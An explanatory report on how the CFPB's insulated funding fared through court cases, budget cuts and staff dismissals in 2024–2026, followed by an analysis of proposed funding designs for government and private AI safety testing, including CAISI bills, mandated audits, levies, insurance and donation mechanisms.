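Congress also barred its own appropriations committees from reviewing the funds, and specified that the director does not need the White House budget office to approve the CFPB's financial plans. But it required a yearly audit by the GAO and a yearly financial report to the committees.

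### The payday lenders' challenge

In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule on high-interest loans. Among other things, it restricted lenders from trying to take a repayment from a borrower's bank account after two attempts had failed. Two associations of lenders sued, arguing that the CFPB's funding violated the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A federal appeals court agreed in 2022.

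The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, concluded from dictionaries and early practice that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a particular source for a particular purpose. Dodd-Frank names the source (the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings") and the purpose (the CFPB's expenses), so it qualifies as an appropriation.

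The lenders objected that the CFPB chose its own budget. Thomas answered that Congress had set the maximum, and that early Congresses often granted sums "not exceeding" a stated amount. In 1803, for example, Congress provided up to $50,000 for gunboats, and President Jefferson reported that he had not spent it because the danger had passed. The lenders also objected that the funding had no time limit. But the Constitution limits only army appropriations to two years, and the first Congress let the Post Office and the customs service fund themselves from their own revenue indefinitely. The lenders also warned that Congress could exempt every civilian agency from yearly funding votes in the same way. Thomas replied that they had offered no defensible reading of the clause that required Congress to specify more than the money's source and purpose.

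Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought this test would let Congress give an agency any amount from any source "until the end of time". He accepted that other agencies had some of the CFPB's privileges, but said none had combined them all. The early Post Office had a narrow task, charged fees that Congress had listed in detail, and handed its surplus to the Treasury. The CFPB has broad powers over a large part of the economy, takes money from a body it doesn't regulate, and keeps what it doesn't spend.

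Alito also warned that a president could now threaten to dismiss the CFPB's director unless he drew the amount the president wanted. In 2010, Congress had given the director a five-year term and let the president remove him only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. Alito's dissent was mainly about an agency with too much money and too little supervision, but the same threat works just as well for a president who wants the agency to have no money.

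### A lower limit and mass dismissals

The 2025 budget law cut the percentage in the formula from 12 to 6.5, as the current text in PolicyRisk's *Funding; Penalties and Fines* shows. On the fiscal 2022 figures, the new percentage would have limited the CFPB's funding to about $398 million, $244 million less than it requested that year. The Senate removed the clauses on state AI laws and the PCAOB from the same bill, but the cut to the CFPB stayed in.

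Meanwhile, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, had become the CFPB's acting director. Congress had said the CFPB did not need that office's consent. The employees' union sued in February 2025 to stop the administration from shutting the agency down, and in March a district judge issued an injunction restricting mass dismissals.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit remands NTEU v. CFPB to district court* (2026) reports that an appeals panel overturned the injunction in August 2025, holding that most of the union's claims belonged in the separate system for civil service disputes. In December the full appeals court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case. In March 2026 the administration presented a new plan to cut the staff from 1,174 to 556, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). In June,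 in the D.C. Circuit's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026), the full court refused to let those dismissals start immediately and asked the district judge to reconsider the injunction in light of the new plan. The court has not decided how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created.

### What counts as "earnings"

Vought's lawyers also found a way to stop the money without changing the law. From 2022 the Federal Reserve paid more interest to the banks that keep deposits with it than it earned on its own securities. In 2024 the difference was just over $68 billion. In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" meant

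earnings = revenue − interest expenses

If the Federal Reserve receives $100 billion and pays $110 billion in interest, its earnings under this definition are negative and the CFPB can draw nothing. The CFPB expected to run out of money that quarter. The department thought it should ask Congress for an appropriation, a step the 2010 law had been designed to avoid.

A retired Harvard law professor, Hal Scott, had proposed this reading in the *Wall Street Journal* five days after the Supreme Court's decision. Companies that the CFPB was suing then argued for it in court. The CFPB itself opposed it in 2024 and called the companies' definition "cramped".

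The argument has some basis, since people often use "earnings" to mean profits and the law tells the director what to do if the CFPB's money will not be enough. But under that clause he must report how far the CFPB's needs exceed the maximum draw, which suggests that Congress was thinking of a limit that had become too low rather than a source that had disappeared. The department's reading would also have the odd result that the Federal Reserve could shut down a consumer regulator by raising interest rates to fight inflation.

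Three district judges have rejected the theory, in December 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, all three took "earnings" to mean revenue before expenses. The most recent judge, in Oregon, pointed out that the Justice Department had subtracted only the interest, not all the expenses. She also ruled that the acting director must request whatever he determines is reasonably necessary. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia brought the Oregon case. According to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026), it was the first in which a court found that the refusal to request money also violated the Constitution's separation of powers.

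By then the administration had suspended the policy, according to *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* (Hill, 2026). A higher court could still interpret "earnings" differently.

### Money without much enforcement

The lawsuits kept the CFPB open, but it did less than before. A GAO report, summarised in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, found that the CFPB had closed 83 per cent of its examinations of companies and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. Its staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069 between January 2025 and July 2026. The CFPB used to begin about 29 enforcement actions a year, but it began one between April 2025 and October 2026.

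That case ended with a $1 fine against a firm that could not account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits. Under the 2010 law, the CFPB can use a fund of past penalties to compensate victims of conduct it has fined, so even a token fine may allow it to compensate the firm's customers. It is harder to find a similar reason for the CFPB's decision in 2025 to cancel an order that would have made Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees.

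The CFPB's leaders describe these changes as a choice of priorities. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* reports that the leaders now favour cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and that most of the companies released from 16 other orders had already paid what they owed. An elected president is entitled to change an agency's priorities, but it is hard to explain only one new action in a year and a half by these new priorities, because fraud with identifiable victims has surely not become so rare.

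New actions fell by about 98 per cent while staff fell by only 39 per cent, so a shortage of staff cannot explain most of the decline.

Vought's term ended in August 2026, and the CFPB's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, replaced him as acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). President Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, for the permanent post in June. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but they would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, to restore the old funding limit. *The CFPB Has Retreated*, in the National Law Review, suggests that the CFPB could regain its former importance in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

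### A maximum but no minimum

The funding held up well against the pressure it was designed to withstand. The percentage stayed at 12 from fiscal 2013 until the 2025 law, even in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Opponents could not shrink the CFPB with a line in a spending bill, and a late budget did not interrupt its funding. AHRQ, by contrast, repeatedly had to fight off House bills to abolish it.

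But the same funding gave the CFPB little protection against a majority willing to change the law itself. As with PCORI's trust fund, opponents needed to win only once, and although the CFPB did not depend on the yearly budget bill, other bills could still hurt it.

The funding arrangement gave even less protection against the executive. The 2010 law set a maximum and let the director choose any amount below it, much as Congress's "up to $10 million" lets the head of NIST decide how much CAISI gets. The law's drafters evidently expected a director who would want to use the money. A law that ordered the Federal Reserve to transfer a fixed sum every quarter would have prevented the dispute over requests, but it would not have made the director bring any cases. Similarly, a larger budget would not have protected CAISI from the White House.

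The employees and the states had more success in court because the 2010 law also requires the CFPB to perform certain tasks. The agency cannot lawfully dismiss everyone who performs them, whatever its budget.

### The democratic objection

Elections are supposed to change what the government does. Under a yearly appropriation, an agency's money stops unless both chambers of Congress agree to continue it, so a newly elected majority in either one can regularly insist on changes. Ending the CFPB's funding requires the agreement of both chambers and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. An ordinary bill to do that also needs 60 votes in the Senate. A Congress elected in the aftermath of a financial crisis thus made its view of consumer protection hard for later Congresses to revise.

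Alito gave examples from the months before the 2024 decision. The CFPB had warned lenders against refusing credit because of a borrower's immigration status, started work on removing medical bills from credit reports, and proposed to limit overdraft fees, perhaps to as little as $3. He conceded that these policies might be wise, but Congress had not specifically authorised any of them and could not withhold the money for them. People who like the policies might not accept the same funding for an agency they distrusted. Public choice theory also supports the objection, because funding that protects officials from lobbyists also protects them from legislators who might catch waste or overreach.

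The events of 2025 and 2026 add to the objection by showing that the arrangement also limits members of Congress who want the CFPB to do more. Without a yearly CFPB budget, they can't use one to set minimum spending or attach conditions. Legislators gave up some of their control in 2010, and much of it passed to the president.

Defenders of the arrangement say it is normal for financial regulators. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in 2024 that no federal bank regulator depends on ordinary appropriations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them for its costs, and the Federal Reserve's governing board charges the regional Reserve Banks. The CFPB took over most of its powers from such regulators. Nearly two-thirds of all federal spending in fiscal 2022 did not need periodic approval.

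Alito replied that most of those regulators collect money from the firms they supervise or serve. Those firms will complain if the bill rises, which provides some check on spending, whereas nobody has a similar reason to watch how much the CFPB draws. But the FDA's experience shows that firms that pay a regulator also gain influence over its work. The CFPB's funding avoids that influence but loses the check on spending. Kagan's examples show that insulated funding is common and lawful, which was the issue before the court, but they don't show that it is good policy.

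A stronger reply is that elected politicians kept other ways to correct the CFPB. Congress can overturn a new regulation by simple majority if the president agrees, as it did in 2025 with the CFPB's limit on overdraft fees. That year it also reduced the funding that the CFPB's formula allows. Since 2020 the president has been able to replace the director at will, so voters who choose a new president can get a new policy within weeks.

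The democratic objection was therefore much more serious before 2020, when the law protected both the director from removal and the agency's funding. Congress probably could not restore the protection from removal now, even by replacing the director with a commission. As National Law Review's *The Supreme Court Opinions in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook* explains, the court ruled in June 2026 that the president may also remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, although it suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception.

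## Funding designs proposed for AI safety

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least six plans that would affect who tests AI models or who shares in the industry's wealth. Most would either allow Congress to spend more on CAISI or order developers to hire private auditors. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to take half the shares of AI companies would raise by far the most money, but it reserves none of it for testing. Economists have also designed ways to pay for public goods through insurance and conditional donations, which would not need a yearly vote in Congress.

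Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who would pay under the main proposals

Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the CAISI bill that a House committee approved in June, also wrote two broader plans with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. Another House bill, Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would also write CAISI into law. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Sanders's bill is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

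| Plan | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who controls the spending | What ends it | Does it fund testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee's CAISI bill | Taxpayers | Congress, each year | Commerce Department | A yearly budget without the money | Only if Congress appropriates the money |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Taxpayers | Congress, each year | Head of NIST | A yearly budget without the money, or the end of six years | Only if Congress appropriates the money |
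| Great American AI Act (draft) | Taxpayers, verifiers and developers | Congress for CAISI; developers and verifiers for private checks | CAISI and private verifiers | A yearly budget without the money, or the end of three years | Partly, and it also orders private checks |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Developers and the firms they hire | Private auditors and verifiers | A new law | No, it orders developers to pay |
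| ARI's framework | Developers, for private verifiers; not stated for government examiners | Not stated | A federal regulator | The end of nine years, unless Congress renews it | Yes, but without naming a sum |
| Sanders's bill | AI companies, in new shares | The law sets the tax; Congress votes on payments | A seven-member commission and Congress | A new law | No |

### Permission to spend

The House committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger sum but did not want the question to delay the bill. The bill also limits how many technical experts the centre may hire under a special hiring power. Obernolte withdrew both a proposal to remove this limit and his $100 million amendment.

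Lieu's bill would authorise only $10 million, for fiscal 2027 alone. It would require the head of NIST to establish CAISI "subject to the availability of appropriations", so if Congress provided no money, NIST would have no duty to set up the centre.

A permanent legal basis could still be useful. Under Lieu's bill, NIST would have to send two committees a summary of CAISI's budget and goals each year, soon after the president's budget request. Staff, companies and members of the public could confidentially report breaches of scientific integrity. These rules might have helped in 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. But the bill allows testing without requiring it, and does not require CAISI to publish anything. It also bars every government agency from using information that companies share with CAISI to regulate them. That would make developers more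 willing to cooperate, but it would also keep the test results out of any decision about whether a model is safe to release.

The legal research group LawAI says the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year and move CAISI out of NIST. CAISI would also license private companies to check developers' work. According to Roll Call, the money would cover fiscal 2027 to 2029, licence fees would supplement it, and CAISI's powers would end three years after the law took effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, says the funding is also meant to give the government enough experts of its own to check the private companies' results.

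If CAISI left NIST, it would no longer compete with the agency's other scientists for money, but the move wouldn't protect it from the White House. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft takes its section on CAISI from another bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, under which the commerce secretary would appoint the director.

The draft combined this money with a three-year ban on many state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the ban. ARI, which had asked Congress for more CAISI funding in April, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation. The groups most likely to campaign for the money therefore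 opposed part of the draft that contained it.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced seven weeks later, kept the private checks and narrowed the limit on state laws, but authorised no money. Obernolte's separate CAISI bill still included $20 million a year.

### Making developers hire their own examiners

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on a developer as it grows. A "large" frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and over three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework (its rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risks) and pay an outside auditor each year to check that it followed those rules. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a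 licensed verifier to judge whether the rules were good enough. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies fall into the top group.

Verifiers would report at least every six months. If one concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model. A developer that refused to cooperate could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

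The FRONTIER Act would give the government a lot of skilled work without funding it. A new official at the Commerce Department would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, judge whether every part of each verifier's plan was adequate, and review accident reports. Developers would pay the department fees, but only enough to cover the cost of keeping a register of developers. Congress would have to fund the rest separately.

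Developers could not make an auditor's payment depend on the audit's findings, and neither side could own a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's draft bill would similarly let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This rule prevents the most obvious form of bribery, but it does much less to stop auditors from pleasing clients in order to be hired again, which was the main problem with financial auditors and with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

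Suppose a developer pays an auditor $10 million a year and would normally keep it for four more years. If an honest but harsh report creates a 30 per cent chance that the developer will replace the auditor next year, the report costs the auditor $12 million in expected income. That is more than its fee for the year, even though no payment formally depends on the audit's result.

Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry, or if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous and it had not warned of the problem. That could make honesty the better business decision, provided the official who grants licences is willing to revoke them. Congress's audit office would also report each year on how independent the verifiers were.

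Trahan's office argues in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private verifiers are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says another reason to use them instead of simply funding CAISI is that "the tests don't exist yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on methods that nobody has developed.

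The lack of good tests is at least as strong an argument for public funding. A verifier that spends $50 million inventing a better test can publish it, which helps its competitors, or keep it secret, which leaves other verifiers using worse tests. It may prefer to skip the research and sell the tests it already has. The bill partly counters this, because a verifier whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence. But that gives verifiers more reason to keep up with each other than to pay for basic research that all of them could use. CAISI could do and publish that research, and private verifiers could then compete at applying it.

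### Government examiners first

ARI's plan assumes that no healthy market for verifiers exists and that one may never develop. Government staff would therefore do all the examinations at first. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. The government would still do some of the examinations so that its staff kept their skills, and only the government could decide whether a developer's safety rules were strict enough.

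Developers would pay the private verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs. Verifiers would have to rotate, and a marked difference between two examinations of the same developer would lead to a review. These rules are closer to the Gujarat experiment than the FRONTIER Act's are, because they combine a central fund with assigned examiners and checks on their work.

ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer. Such a limit is hard to meet when there are few developers. If five developers paid equal fees, a verifier that worked for all five would get 20 per cent of its income from each, so no verifier could meet a 15 per cent limit without other customers. ARI would set the limit according to the size of the market, so it could be loose at first, when verifiers would depend most on their clients.

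The weakest part of the plan is the government's own funding. ARI calls for dedicated money and special hiring powers but does not say how much money is needed or where it would come from. Phase one would therefore depend on an appropriation unless Congress chose another way to fund it, and the fund for verifiers would have no role until phase two.

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. They want developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and they want outside checks and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes strong government oversight but does not mention who would pay for it, who would set the amount or how long the funding would last. The sponsors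 were still asking for advice on the text, so they may add a funding clause.

### State laws on AI audits

California's 2025 law requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. It also planned a public computing cluster that researchers could use, provided the legislature later funded it. Illinois passed its own frontier-model law in 2026, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

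The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. If the federal system lacked money or willing officials, states could not fill the gap with their own audit rules. Jacobs and her colleagues would let states adopt stronger protections. ARI would let compliance with a federal rule count as compliance with a state rule only if the federal rule was at least as strict.

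### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half the company. Congress could then spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year.

If the tax did not change the $1.5 trillion value at which Anthropic went public, the government's half would be worth $750 billion, and 5 per cent of that would be $37.5 billion a year from one company. One dollar in every 375 would fund a $100 million CAISI. But the bill assigns the money to direct payments to the public and to living standards, including health care, education and housing. It also bars any payment that would require selling shares. A fast-growing company usually reinvests its profits instead of paying dividends, so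 it isn't clear where the cash would come from.

The shares could do more for safety than the payments. A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and choose company directors, with public safety as one of its goals. It could press a developer to spend more on safety research without needing an appropriation. Owning half of every frontier developer could also reduce the pressure to race, since an owner gains little when one of its companies takes customers from another. But the bill prevents most of this benefit by forbidding the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates competitors. The sponsor had good reason to include that rule, because the same coordination could raise prices.

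Public ownership would also create a conflict of interest. If CAISI found a dangerous flaw in a model, its report could reduce the value of the fund that paid for people's health care. The president appoints the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and may remove them only for cause, but the Supreme Court has recently rejected similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

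### A levy on AI investment

None of these plans specifies a levy that would pay for CAISI's own tests. A very small one would raise a great deal. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would have raised

0.001 × $725 billion = $725 million

That is more than 70 times CAISI's $10 million, and not much less than Congress gives all of NIST's laboratories. CAISI could not sensibly spend that much within a year or two. A levy of 0.014 per cent, or $14 on every $100,000 invested, would raise the $100 million Obernolte wanted.

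The companies that send the money to the government would not necessarily bear the whole cost, because they could raise their prices. How much they could pass on depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price:

customers' share of the cost = seller response ÷ (seller response + buyer response)

If a 1 per cent rise in price led companies to supply 2 per cent more and customers to buy 1 per cent less, customers would bear two-thirds of the levy, about $483 million, and the companies would bear the other $242 million. The companies might pass part of their share on to their chip suppliers. Any one customer would pay only slightly more. If investment accounts for half the price of an AI service and the company passes on the whole levy, a business that spends $10,000 a month would pay $5 more a month.

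A levy this small would also do little economic damage. The usual estimate of the loss from investment that a tax discourages is

loss = ½ × response × (tax rate)² × investment

If investment falls by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent added to its cost, the loss from a 0.1 per cent levy is about $360,000, compared with $725 million in revenue. The loss grows with the square of the rate, so a 10 per cent levy would cause a loss 10,000 times as large. The formula also assumes that the lost investment would have been good for society, which is one of the points disputed in the debate about AI safety.

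Avoidance is a bigger practical problem. Companies could describe an AI data centre as ordinary cloud storage or rent computers from a firm that the law did not cover. Some investment might move abroad, although few companies would choose a country to save 0.1 per cent when electricity prices differ by much more. Total investment is also a poor measure of risk, because it includes Amazon's warehouses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and would pay only through higher prices.

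Congress could instead put a levy on spending on AI development, which the FRONTIER Act already defines. The definition covers training, security and evaluation, however a company treats them in its accounts, and combines the spending of companies under common control. This would make several kinds of avoidance harder. The sums would be smaller, however. Five companies that only just met the bill's top threshold would together spend about $17 billion a year, so raising $100 million from them would take a levy of about 0.6 per cent. The actual rate could be lower, since at least some companies spend far more than the threshold.

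A threshold would keep small firms from paying the levy directly. Their suppliers would still pass on some of the cost, but a start-up that spent $2 million a year on cloud computing would pay at most $2,000 more under the 0.1 per cent levy. The levy should apply only to spending above the threshold. Otherwise a company whose spending rose from $999 million to $1 billion would go from owing nothing to owing $1 million, and might cut $1 million of research to avoid the levy.

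### Research paid for by insurers

If the law made AI developers liable for serious accidents and required them to insure against the cost, their insurers would have a financial reason to study how to prevent accidents. Scholars call this regulation by insurance. Insurers could charge safer developers less and refuse to cover the most dangerous practices.

An insurer would have less reason to pay for this research alone if its competitors could use the results. But by Olson's reasoning, a small number of insurers could agree to share the cost.

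American car insurers have jointly funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. The institute crashes new cars and publishes the results, so drivers can use the research without paying for it. In 2012, without needing a legislature to approve the budget, it introduced a test in which only a small part of a car's front hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 models tested earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers strengthened later models.

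Car insurers could learn from millions of claims, but AI insurers would have no such record of catastrophic accidents. Insurers also limit how much they will pay, which weakens their interest in preventing the worst cases. Under a policy with a $1 billion limit, an insurer facing a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident expects to pay $10 million. A further 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe adds only $1 million, because the insurer's share of the loss stops at $1 billion. The insurer therefore has ten times as much reason to prevent the smaller accident, although the catastrophe's expected cost to society is 100 times as high.

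Shared liability could reduce this problem. The owners of American nuclear plants must help pay for a large accident at any plant once the cost exceeds that plant's own insurance, which gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar rule could make frontier AI developers help pay for one another's accidents. But such a rule could not cover a disaster that bankrupted the whole industry.

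Insurance also depends on somebody being liable. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might persuade firms to become verifiers, but it would remove an insurer's reason to check whether they were careful. ARI would allow some protection while the government was also examining the same risks, and reduce it as private examinations became more important.

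### Donations that depend on other donations

Some donors hold back because they fear that too few others will give. An assurance contract addresses this fear by collecting the money only if pledges reach a target. Crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter use this method.

Suppose it would cost $1 million to develop a free test for deceptive AI models, and 100 donors each value the test at $15,000. If all of them pledge $10,000, each comes out $5,000 ahead. If only 60 pledge, the organisers collect nothing, so no one loses money. But a donor who expects the project to fail has no reason to pledge, so it may fail just because everyone expects it to.

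In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution in which the organiser promises to pay backers a bonus if the project misses its target. If the bonus is $500, a donor who pledges gains $500 if too few others pledge, and $5,000 if everyone else does. If he doesn't pledge, the project fails and he gets nothing. Pledging is therefore his best choice whatever he expects the others to do. If everyone reasons this way, the project reaches its target and the organiser pays no bonus.

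The result is less certain when there are more possible donors than the project needs. If 150 people each value the test at $15,000, someone who expects 100 others to pledge does better by keeping his money. The organiser must also estimate what people would pay and be able to afford the bonuses if he is wrong. If 60 people had pledged, the bonuses would cost $30,000. In laboratory experiments, Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that bonuses for early backers made projects more likely to succeed.

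This method suits a single project better than a permanent testing centre, which would need a new campaign each year. It might work well among developers. Five companies could each promise $20 million for a shared testing laboratory on condition that all five paid, so none would fear subsidising its rivals. But the companies would then control the laboratory's budget, and any one of them could end the agreement by refusing to renew it.

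### Matching many small gifts

Quadratic funding divides a pool of matching money according to how many people support each project, as well as how much they give. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl described it in 2018, and Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used it since 2019. If c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts, the project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

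A project with 100 donors who each give $1 receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool, while a project with one donor who gives $100 receives only that $100.

The formula works because it rewards donors for the benefit their gifts provide to others. If S is the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, a small extra gift from a donor who has given c increases the project's funding by S ÷ √c times that extra amount. With 100 donors giving $1 each, the multiple is 100. Each donor will keep giving until one more dollar for the project is worth only √c ÷ S dollars to him, which is one cent in this example. If all the donors do this, their values add up to exactly one dollar, which meets Samuelson's condition.

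False names and collusion can empty the matching pool. A person who gives a project $100 under 100 false names, $1 from each, turns it into $10,000, and he can keep the profit if he controls the project. Identity checks can catch false names, but they don't stop 100 real people from agreeing to fund one another's projects. AI companies could also ask thousands of employees to give a dollar each to research the companies prefer.

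Even with honest donors, quadratic funding only determines how to divide the matching pool, and someone still has to provide the money. When the pool is too small, organisers reduce the matches, which weakens the incentive to give. The number of supporters is also an uncertain guide to the value of technical research. A foundation with a large budget and too few staff could still use the method for part of its grants, since it would draw on the judgement of many people outside the foundation.

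### Big firms and bad spending

Compulsory fees and audits may become the kind of barrier to smaller competitors that Stigler described, depending on whether the charge is fixed or proportional to spending. The smallest company that needs an audit under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI development. If an audit costs $3 million, that company would spend 0.9 per cent of its AI budget on it, while a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.03 per cent. A levy of 0.1 per cent of spending would take the same share from both.

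A company that spends $333 million a year is not a start-up, and small firms would owe nothing. The objection is therefore weaker against a levy than against fixed audit costs, though it would be stronger against both if Congress lowered the thresholds. Licensing could also protect the first few verifiers from new competitors, who would have to satisfy rules written with the existing firms in mind. The yearly report required by the FRONTIER Act would cover barriers to entry in the verification market, but nobody would have to act on it.

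Critics also fear that an agency with guaranteed money will spend it badly. A fixed percentage of AI investment makes this more likely, because the income would grow with the industry even if the need for testing did not. The government could avoid this by approving a budget first and then setting the rate needed to fund it, as it does for drug reviews and audit inspections. Money left over at the end of the year could reduce the next year's charge. These rules would also leave less uncommitted money of the kind that other groups claimed from California's tobacco tax.

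An end date gives Congress another way to correct mistakes, but it also lets opponents close a good programme by doing nothing. The Great American AI Act sets a three-year limit, which is very short for an office that must first hire specialists and write rules. By the time the office had much to show, Congress would be deciding whether to keep it. ARI's proposal allows nine years, which would give Congress more evidence, and requires Congress's audit office to review each part of the system before the deadline.
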